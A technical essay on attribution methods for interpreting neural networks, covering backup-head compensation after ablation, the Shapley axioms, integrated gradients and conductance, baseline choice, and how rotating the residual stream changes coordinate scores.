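The case is less clear for the name movers. Of the ten heads that their experiment could reach in GPT-2 small, seven fitted the model, all with negative slopes. By far the steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the predicted name, and the next was −0.13. But a negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, so a head that already supports the right name also has one if it supports that name more when the name movers are gone. The backups that Gong and colleagues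 measured behaved this way as a group. Their direct contribution was positive from the start, and they responded gradually as more name movers were removed. For these heads, the two papers disagree mainly about whether a response built into the intact network should count as compensation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism compensates on the same task. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.32 came from heads known to suppress the predicted name, which suppressed it less, 0.51 from a net increase in the contributions of other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalization. Those other heads and MLPs may include some that also suppress the name, so reduced suppression may account for more than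 0.32 logits.

They then compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data, after removing similar amounts of direct contribution. The table shows three of them. For the last two columns, Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that would otherwise respond. All values are in logits, and a negative drop means the payoff rose.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Drop in payoff | Drop with backups frozen | Drop with backups and suppressors frozen |
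|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the response offsets the whole loss, mostly through weaker suppression. Ablation is less misleading in the largest model, where about two thirds of the removed contribution shows up as a drop in the payoff. Freezing the backups still increases that drop by 0.30, which shows that they respond. The freezing test itself may be unreliable, because in the 2.8-billion-parameter model the drop with both groups frozen is twice the contribution removed. Freezing may cause some of that extra damage by giving later layers a mixture of activations from the intact and the damaged network.

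## Axioms, and integrated gradients as the continuous version

Once the researcher has defined the game, the four Shapley axioms allow only one division of the payoff, and that division gives credit to a dormant backup. Whether this credit makes sense therefore depends on the axioms, some of which are easier to defend than others when applied to the parts of a network.

### Efficiency

The literature on neural networks usually calls this axiom completeness. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat it as part of the attribution question, since anyone dividing a payoff wants to divide all of it. The axiom requires researchers to split effects that belong to several units jointly. If a network needs both A and B to earn one point, the point belongs to the pair, and no experiment can show how much of it is A's.

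Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosophy of explanation. Beetles of a certain species grow long wings at some temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. For a beetle with both, the temperature is the better explanation, because the long wings would not have grown without it, while only one of the mutations was needed. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing the outcome among the three causes. But the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first, in agreement with the philosophers. The 1/6 is hard to interpret, because we can't tell from it whether the mutation was necessary, or whether it was enough at that temperature.

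Some researchers reject the completeness axiom. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues for using integrated gradients to score internal units. One commenter tentatively replied that completeness is not a property we need or want, and that no sensible method can have it, in networks or in attribution generally. The response, also tentative, was that scores need some kind of normalization and that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions.

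Attribution scores can be useful without satisfying completeness. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) places the Shapley value in the overlap of two families. Random-order values are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions over orders of arrival, and they satisfy completeness whatever the weights. Semivalues weight coalitions only by size, so they treat all players alike, but their scores need not add up to any particular total. The Banzhaf value is a semivalue, and so is the leave-one-out effect, which puts all its weight on the largest coalitions. Both satisfy the other three axioms. Completeness is unnecessary for finding out what happens when a filter is missing, but it is needed to report that 20 filters account for 60% of a network's accuracy.

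Even complete scores describe only the change from the baseline. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0. At $x=1$ the output is 2, so the input scores 2, yet increasing $x$ would lower the output because it is already at its maximum. Similarly, a neuron with a high score may already be at its best activation, in which case amplifying it would do harm.

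### Symmetry and null players

Sundararajan and Najmi call the justification of symmetry obvious, and for two neurons in the same layer it probably is. Units in different layers are less alike, because one may cause the other. Kumar and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to drop symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A network's layers provide such an order, but the result depends heavily on the removal method. If A alone determines B's activation, and the payoff is 1 only when both are present, then under ablation adding A first gains nothing and B receives the full 1. Under conditional replacement, B's activation can be inferred from A's, so A receives the full 1. The symmetric value under ablation gives each 1/2, which at least doesn't depend on an assumption about which should come first.

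The null-player axiom does not guarantee that a feature irrelevant to the prediction scores zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have a value of zero. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that is enough to fix the prediction. For example, suppose the output is 1 when either of two units is on, and each unit is independently on for half of all inputs. If A is on and B is off for the current input, A's activation is enough to fix the output at 1, so B is irrelevant. With resampling, the payoffs are 0.75 with neither unit intact, 1 with only A, 0.5 with only B, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for A and −0.125 for B.

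This is consistent with the axiom, because B changes the payoff when A is missing. The axiom applies only to units that make no difference in any coalition, including those that leave the network heavily damaged.

### Additivity

Additivity is the hardest axiom to motivate. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The sum of two unrelated games usually means nothing, so it isn't clear why a player's score in the combined game should equal the sum of their scores in the separate games.

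To show what the additivity axiom contributes, Kumar and colleagues describe a rule without it: null players get nothing, and all others split the payoff equally. If three units independently add 0, 1 and 3 to the payoff, this rule gives them 0, 2 and 2, while the Shapley value gives them 0, 1 and 3. Additivity therefore makes the scores informative when the payoff is a sum. It doesn't help when the payoff is a product, because if the activations are independent and average zero, the Shapley value of each of the $d$ factors is $1/d$ of the product, whatever their sizes. Activations of 10 and 0.1 each score 1/2, although adding 1 to the first would raise the product by 0.1 and adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10. The equal split is reasonable as an account of ablation, since setting either activation to zero makes the product zero, but it is useless for deciding which activation to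 change.

The complaint that sums of games are meaningless is weaker for networks than for businesses, because accuracy is an average over images and a logit difference is one logit minus another. With additivity, a head's score for the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits equals its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", as most researchers would expect. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity more generally, arguing that attribution forces a linear description onto a function, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has.

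An axiom called consistency can also replace additivity in deriving the Shapley value. It requires that if a unit's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be at least as large too. The equal-split rule violates consistency. If two units contribute 1 and 3, it gives each of them 2. If the second unit's contribution rises to 5, it gives each of them 3, so the first unit's score rises even though its own contributions haven't changed.

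Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency makes the symmetry axiom unnecessary, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Adding three units in one fixed order and giving each its marginal contribution satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms, but if the payoff is the product of the three activations, the last unit gets all the credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a restricted form of symmetry and proves that only Shapley values satisfy it along with completeness, a restricted form of consistency, and a zero score for missing inputs. Consistency is easier to justify than additivity, so this proof is the better argument for using Shapley values in a network.

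### Turning up all units together

The axioms so far concern players who are either in or out. Activations are continuous, so a researcher can also restore a unit partially. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to continuous quantities. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied their method to neural networks under the name integrated gradients.

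Their starting point was a weakness of ordinary gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change. Suppose the output rises with an activation until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, although the activation has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from the baseline $b$ to the actual activations $h$:

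$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(h_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(h-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a score of 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how the formula follows from the Shapley value. They divide each unit's change into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a player. In a random order of all these players, the first fraction $\alpha$ includes about a fraction $\alpha$ of each unit's steps, so the activations at that point are close to $b+\alpha(h-b)$. One more step by unit $i$ changes the payoff by about the gradient with respect to that unit times $(h_i-b_i)/m$. As $m$ grows, the random routes approach the straight line from $b$ to $h$, and the sum of the payoff changes from unit $i$'s steps approaches the integral above, provided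 the payoff is smooth.

The payoff $x_1^2x_2$, with activations (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows the difference. Neither unit earns anything alone, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. On the straight line both activations equal $\alpha$, and the gradients are $2x_1x_2=2\alpha^2$ and $x_1^2=\alpha^2$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13$$

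With $m$ steps per unit, the first unit's Shapley value is $\tfrac23-\tfrac{1}{6m}$, which is 0.5 for one step, 0.583 for two and 0.65 for ten. This is the same player-splitting effect as before, except that here every unit is split into the same number of steps.

The two methods agree if the payoff is a sum of products and no product contains the same activation more than once. They differ when a unit's own effect is curved, as with $x_1^2$, or when the payoff has a kink. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider the equal split naive in the extreme case of $x_1^{100}x_2$, where integrated gradients give the first unit 100/101 of the credit.

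Another example favors the Shapley value. Let the payoff be the smaller of two activations, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the first activation a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But setting the second activation to zero reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients can thus give a score of zero to a unit whose ablation removes the entire payoff, which is a serious fault if the goal is to predict ablations.

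### Conductance

Integrated gradients originally scored inputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended them to hidden neurons with a score called conductance. The input still moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. By the chain rule, each input's influence on the output is a sum over the neurons of a hidden layer, and a neuron's conductance is the total influence that passes through it. The conductances in any one layer add up to the total change in the output. Adding them across ten layers would count that change ten times, whereas in Neuron Shapley the scores of filters in all layers add up to one total.

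Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the definition to

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output and $y$ is the neuron's activation as the input changes. This is integrated gradients along whatever curve the hidden activations happen to follow. The alternative, which Apollo Research uses, is to draw a straight line between the baseline and actual activations of the hidden layer itself.

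Conductance and integrated gradients along a straight line between the layer's activations can disagree. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, two neurons have activations $x$ and $x^2$, and the payoff is their product. Conductance follows the curve $(x, x^2)$ and gives the neurons 1/3 and 2/3. A straight line between the same endpoints, (0, 0) and (1, 1), gives each neuron 1/2. Each point on the curve comes from an actual input, even if that input is only a dimmed photograph. The straight line may pass through combinations of activations that no input produces, but its scores depend only on the layer's activations and what the later layers do with them.

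Another axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is sensible when scoring inputs. But hidden neurons are part of the implementation, so when scoring them, the axiom can apply only to the layers after them. Conductance also depends on how the earlier layers drive the neurons.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. They also correlated several scores with the effect of ablating single filters. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for an earlier gradient score called internal influence, and 0.07 for the size of the activation. Multiplying the activation by its gradient gave the highest correlation,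 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the test, since ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient.

Their other test asked which filters help to tell image classes apart. They trained small classifiers on the top filters from each ranking, with these average accuracies over four sets of five classes:

| Ranking | 5 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |
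| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |

With 20 filters, conductance leads gradient times activation by only about 3 points, down from 12, though it stays well ahead of the other two rankings. But in Ghorbani and Zou's later comparison, conductance was clearly worse than the Shapley value at finding the filters whose joint removal does the most damage.

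Because conductance follows attribution from particular inputs, it can also connect neurons to parts of an image. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) ranked the neurons of one layer by the attribution they received from the area around one of two traffic lights in a photograph. After they removed the top 1%, the attributions moved to the other light, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance instead lowered confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the same kind of score to language models that rank search results.

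### What the calculations cost

Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and each calculation covers every unit in the layer. By comparison, a single sampled ordering of 10,000 units takes 10,000 runs of the network, and a Shapley estimate needs many orderings. However, integrated gradients require a payoff with useful gradients. Accuracy on a single image jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so researchers have to use a logit, a probability or a loss instead.

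A commenter on the Apollo post pointed out that ablation is faster than integrated gradients for one unit. Gradients gain an advantage as the number of scores grows. To measure how strongly each of $d$ units in one layer affects the final loss through each of $d$ units in the next, ablation takes $d^2$ runs. Integrated gradients with $m$ steps take about $dm$ pairs of forward and backward passes. With 1,000 units per layer and 50 steps, ablation takes a million runs and integrated gradients take about 50,000 pairs of passes.

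Conductance was slow to compute at first, so Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues' formula needs only a gradient and the change in activation at each step. On a small digit classifier, their version took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, though they expected better batching to help. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares the actual and baseline activations directly instead of following a path, took 15 seconds.

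DeepLIFT was also more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their baseline values, and compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than that of the integrated version in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. Using a single gradient did about as well as integrating. However, DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.

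### The gap in the uniqueness theorem

To justify integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues first cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity (a slightly stronger additivity), the null-player axiom and implementation invariance. A path method adds up gradients along some route from the baseline to the actual values. They then argued that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs alike.

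The Shapley value also belongs to this family if we allow averages over several paths, because it averages over all paths that change one activation at a time from its baseline to its actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this but preferred integrated gradients, partly because they take less computation and avoid strange mixtures of baseline and actual values. Their uniqueness claim therefore excludes the Shapley value only because it is restricted to single-path methods.

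Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the first step. Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, where greater demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't hold for networks, because raising an activation can lower the output, so the theorem doesn't rule out paths that double back.

Their counterexample uses the payoff $x_1x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and actual values (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The payoff stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 as $x_1$ increases, and falls by 1 as $x_2$ returns to 0. So $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores −1, although the payoff and $x_2$ are both 0 at each end of the path. This rule satisfies all four axioms but is not an average of paths that only move toward the actual values.

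Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this problem. It says that no unit may receive a negative score if the payoff never falls as the activations move from the baseline toward their actual values. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that every method permitted under the enlarged set of axioms is an average of attributions along paths that never double back. Under technical conditions, they extend the result to networks with kinks, such as those made by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

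The axiom is reasonable, but conductance can violate it. As an image brightens from black, a hidden neuron may switch on and then off again. Suppose $x$ rises from 0 to 1, one neuron's activation is $x$, another's is $4x(1-x)$, and the payoff is their product. The second neuron is off at both ends, so ablating it to its baseline activation would change nothing, yet its conductance is −2/3 and the first neuron's is +2/3. Lundstrom and colleagues take conductance as a sign that paths that double back can be useful. The example could equally be a reason to prefer a straight line in the hidden layer.

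The second step also had a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Lerma and Lucas found other symmetric paths in 2021. These paths follow the straight line whenever two inputs have matching values and leave it otherwise, so the symmetry requirement never applies where they deviate. Another axiom, affine scale invariance, is needed to rule them out. It requires that changing an input's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change its score.

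### Later characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only possible method under each of four sets of conditions. The table gives the versions for smooth payoffs.

| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
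| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, null player, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline | A rule for products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality requires each unit's score to be proportional to its activation when the payoff depends only on the sum of the activations and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with activations 5 and 1, which gives a payoff of 216. Integrated gradients split this into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the activations, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46 and so violates the axiom.

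Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, but the situation it suits is common inside a network. If two neurons have identical output vectors, later layers receive only the sum of their activations. A unit of activation from one neuron then has the same effect as a unit from the other, so the proportional split seems clearly better.

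Symmetric monotonicity generalizes the idea. If the payoff is everywhere at least as sensitive to one unit as to another, the first unit's score divided by the change in its activation must be at least as large as the second's. In the example, the payoff is always equally sensitive to both neurons, so these ratios must be equal. Integrated gradients give 36 for each neuron, while the Shapley value gives 34 for one and 46 for the other.

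The last row of the table is less persuasive. Its rule divides the credit for a product in proportion to the variables' powers, so the 2/3 and 1/3 split for $x_1^2x_2$ is assumed rather than derived. Continuity then extends the rule to other smooth functions, since polynomials can approximate them.

Sarpong and Commey accept that a formula is better supported when several sets of axioms lead to it, but object that each set fixes the path in advance. In the last three rows, the straight line follows from other conditions, so the objection doesn't apply to them. All four rows do take a baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

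### Consistency under coordinate changes

Apollo Research proposes a different fifth axiom for hidden layers. These layers often have no obvious privileged basis, so scores should still make sense when a researcher describes the same activations in other coordinates. If the new axes are at right angles to each other and one of them points along the activation vector, that axis should receive all the credit and the others none.

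The activation (3, 4) lies entirely along the direction (0.6, 0.8). On the straight line to it from a baseline of zero, the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is always 0, so that direction gets no credit. A path that raises the first coordinate and then the second passes through (3, 0), where the perpendicular component is −2.4. If the payoff depends on that component, the perpendicular direction can receive credit even though the final activation contains none of it. The post sketches a proof that, for any path other than the straight line, this happens for some function.

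The sketch begins with Friedman's theorem, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues identified. Adding non-decreasing positivity would close it. The argument also assumes that the path stays the same when the coordinates change. If the researcher instead recalculates the Shapley value with the new axes as players, every perpendicular coordinate equals its baseline of zero and scores zero, as the axiom requires. The axiom as worded therefore doesn't exclude the Shapley value. The stronger requirement that the same path be used in every coordinate system does exclude it, because recalculating the Shapley value after a rotation changes which mixtures of activations the researcher tests.

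On a single input, the axiom also implies that the direction that matters is always the one in which the activation points, so every input would have its own feature. This problem came up in the comments. To find directions that a network reuses, Apollo Research combines scores across many inputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

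### The unsolved baseline

None of these theorems determines where the path should start. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend starting from a black image, on which a classifier's scores are close to zero. But a black pixel then equals its baseline and gets zero attribution, even if it is part of the object being classified, such as a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline, or over photographs from the training set. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting the user has to choose, and points out that each choice makes its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

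In hidden layers, baselines also need to be consistent from one layer to the next. Apollo Research considers using the average activation as a baseline, but the average of one layer usually doesn't produce the average of the next. For example, if a neuron's input is −1 or +1 equally often, its average input is 0, which ReLU maps to 0, but its average output is 0.5. The scores for the first layer then explain the change from 0, while the scores for the next layer use 0.5 as the baseline. A baseline of zero has the same problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5. Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

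In a transformer, normalization makes a zero baseline especially awkward. Root-mean-square normalization gives nearly the same result for the stream (3, 4) as for (1.5, 2) or (0.3, 0.4). If the payoff is a logit calculated from the final stream, it hardly changes along the straight line from zero to the actual stream, except very close to zero. The gradients for single coordinates grow as the stream shrinks, so their scores depend partly on the tiny constant added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The skeptical commenter on the Apollo post objected that nobody should care about the derivative at the baseline, and here that derivative can dominate the scores.

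## Coordinates of the residual stream

A score for entry 200 of the residual stream takes for granted that entry 200 is a natural part of the network. The argument against such scores has three steps:

1. One can rotate the stream and adjust the weights around it so that the network gives the same output for every input.
2. The rotation changes the scores of single coordinates.
3. A score that describes what a network computes should not differ between two networks that compute the same thing.

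If all three steps hold, a coordinate's score depends partly on how the network's makers happened to write down its weights.

### Rotating the stream

Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a neuron in the next layer has weights (1, 0), so it receives 3. Along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same stream has coordinates (5, 0) and the neuron's weights are (0.6, −0.8), so the neuron still receives 0.6 × 5 = 3. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) compares this change of coordinates to renaming a temporary variable in a compiler, which changes the stored code but not what the program does.

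Every layer of a transformer adds to the same stream, so the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that this leaves the output unchanged. They write the stream as a row vector and use an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them:

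$$W_{\text{embd}}\to W_{\text{embd}}Q,\quad W_{\text{in}}\to Q^{\top}W_{\text{in}},\quad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}Q,\quad W_{\text{head}}\to Q^{\top}W_{\text{head}}$$

Weights that write to the stream apply the rotation, and weights that read from it undo the rotation.

Normalization comes between writing and reading, so it determines which matrices are possible. Root-mean-square normalization divides the stream by a number that depends only on its length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. But most models then multiply each entry by its own learned gain, and if the gains are unequal, rotating before or after this step generally gives different results. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix and setting them all to 1 fixes this without changing the model's output. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, and *Output-aware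 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction out of the normalization by subtracting the mean from the embeddings and from what each layer writes.

After these changes, every orthogonal matrix is allowed. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number is also harmless, since the division cancels it, but stretching some directions more than others would change the divisor. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that one can also rewrite a network with more coordinates in its stream and keep its function.

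Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream to align its axes with the directions in which it varies most, then delete the directions in which it varies least. This removes up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large activations before compressing a model to 4 bits.

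Far fewer coordinate changes are possible if the gains stay in the normalization steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that models with root-mean-square normalization then generally allow only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Layer normalization allows only reordering and flipping all signs at once. Two coordinates can be rotated into each other only if their gains are equal in every normalization step, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

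A signed permutation only moves each coordinate's score to a new index. In Sweeney's test on four language models, the indices of the ten highest-scoring coordinates did not overlap before and after the permutation, but all ten matched once they were mapped back. One could therefore defend coordinate scores by insisting on the stored form with separate gains, but only if the scores are meant to describe the stored weights rather than the function. Moving the gains into the next weights changes neither the stream nor the output.

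### How the scores change

A simple example has two coordinates, a baseline of zero, and a payoff equal to the first coordinate, $h_1$. If the stream is $(2, 0)$, the original coordinates have Shapley values of 2 and 0. In new axes at 45 degrees to the old ones, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the same stream is $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$. The payoff is now the sum of the two new coordinates divided by $\sqrt2$, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

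The product $h_1h_2$ at (1, 1) shows the opposite effect. The original coordinates score 1/2 each because both are needed. In the new coordinates the payoff is $(c_1^2-c_2^2)/2$, which has no interaction term, and the stream is $(\sqrt2, 0)$, so the first coordinate scores 1 and the second scores 0.

How far can a rotation move a score? If the payoff is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, an axis along the direction $u$ scores $(w\cdot u)(h\cdot u)$. Over all directions, this ranges from

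$$\tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot h-|w||h|\bigr)\quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac12\bigl(w\cdot h+|w||h|\bigr)$$

With $w=(1,0)$ and $h=(1,\sqrt3)$, the total payoff is 1, but a single axis can score anything from −0.5 to 1.5.

If the basis vectors don't have to be at right angles, the scores can be arbitrarily large. The point $(1, 0)$ is the sum of the vectors $(k,1)$ and $(1-k,-1)$, so both of its coordinates in that basis are 1. If the payoff is $h_1$, the coordinates' scores are $k$ and $1-k$, which for $k=100$ are 100 and −99.

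Attention heads allow a skewed basis for their value vectors, which normalization rules out for the stream. A standard head multiplies its value vectors by an output matrix, with nothing non-linear in between, so one can insert any invertible matrix there and cancel it with its inverse. The attention neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues ablated are entries of these value vectors. The network's function therefore determines these neurons' individual scores even less than it determines those of stream coordinates.

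### Corners of a box and a straight line

In a Shapley calculation, each coalition corresponds to a point in activation space where the coordinates in the coalition keep their actual values and the others are set to their baseline. These points are the corners of a box whose edges are parallel to the axes. For a residual stream vector of (3, 4) and a baseline of zero, the corners are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the corners become (0, 0), (3.5, 3.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (3, 4). Only the corners for the empty and full coalitions stay the same. The others lie on the sphere whose diameter is the line between those two, and the basis determines where on the sphere they fall. Rotating the axes therefore changes which ablated networks the experimenter tests.

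Integrated gradients use the straight line between the baseline and the actual stream, which is the same line in every basis. The average gradient along it, $\bar g$, is also the same vector. With axes at right angles, the score of the axis along $u$ is

$$\bigl(u\cdot(h-b)\bigr)\,(u\cdot\bar g)$$

The division among coordinates still changes with the axes. In both of the 45-degree examples above, integrated gradients give the same scores as the Shapley value. But a direction's integrated-gradients score does not depend on how the remaining axes are drawn, whereas its Shapley value can. The payoff $h_1h_2h_3$ at (1, 1, 1) shows the difference when we leave the first axis alone and turn the other two by 45 degrees:

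| Method and axes | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, original axes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, last two axes turned | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, original axes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients, last two axes turned | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The first axis's Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though its direction and activation stay the same. Integrated gradients meet Apollo Research's requirement of consistency between coordinate systems, but the researcher still has to choose which directions to score.

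### Must a score survive rotation?

The requirement that equivalent networks have equal scores is too strong if taken literally. Swapping coordinates 17 and 203 is an orthogonal transformation. If each index had to keep the same score after any such swap, every coordinate would have to receive an equal share of the total.

A more reasonable requirement is that a score should stay with whatever it describes when the basis changes. If two coordinates are swapped, their scores can be swapped too. But a general rotation spreads the old coordinate 17 over all the new coordinates, so its score doesn't belong to any one of them. Sweeney proves that only signed permutations always turn removing one set of coordinates into removing another set. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a corresponding result for comparisons between models, showing that two networks can match exactly up to a change of basis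 without sharing any stream coordinates.

A researcher can keep track of the old direction and score it. The score is then a definite number, but it describes an arbitrary direction unless there is some reason to prefer that direction. Defenders of coordinate scores reply that training provides such a reason.

### Coordinates that training marks out

The architecture makes neurons' axes matter within a network. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated the inputs to the non-linear functions in the early layers of an image classifier, froze those layers and retrained the rest. Retraining couldn't undo the damage, which was similar to the damage from giving the frozen layers random weights. However, separate training runs don't produce the same neurons. When Brown and colleagues matched neurons between two networks as well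 as possible, trained networks corresponded less closely than untrained ones at all but the narrowest width.

The coordinates of the residual stream often differ from random directions, even though the stream has no such non-linear function to set them apart. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found these outliers in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded a size of 6 at some point in a test batch.

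Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of a stream vector would look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. The tails were as heavy as before, or heavier.
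- They rotated a trained model's weights, to test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic favors the stored coordinates. The loss barely changed.
- They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, while the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations.
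- They trained another model with a different rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes. It also performed as well, and the heavy tails almost disappeared.

By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's past gradients, so training depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

Researchers later tested this by training a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

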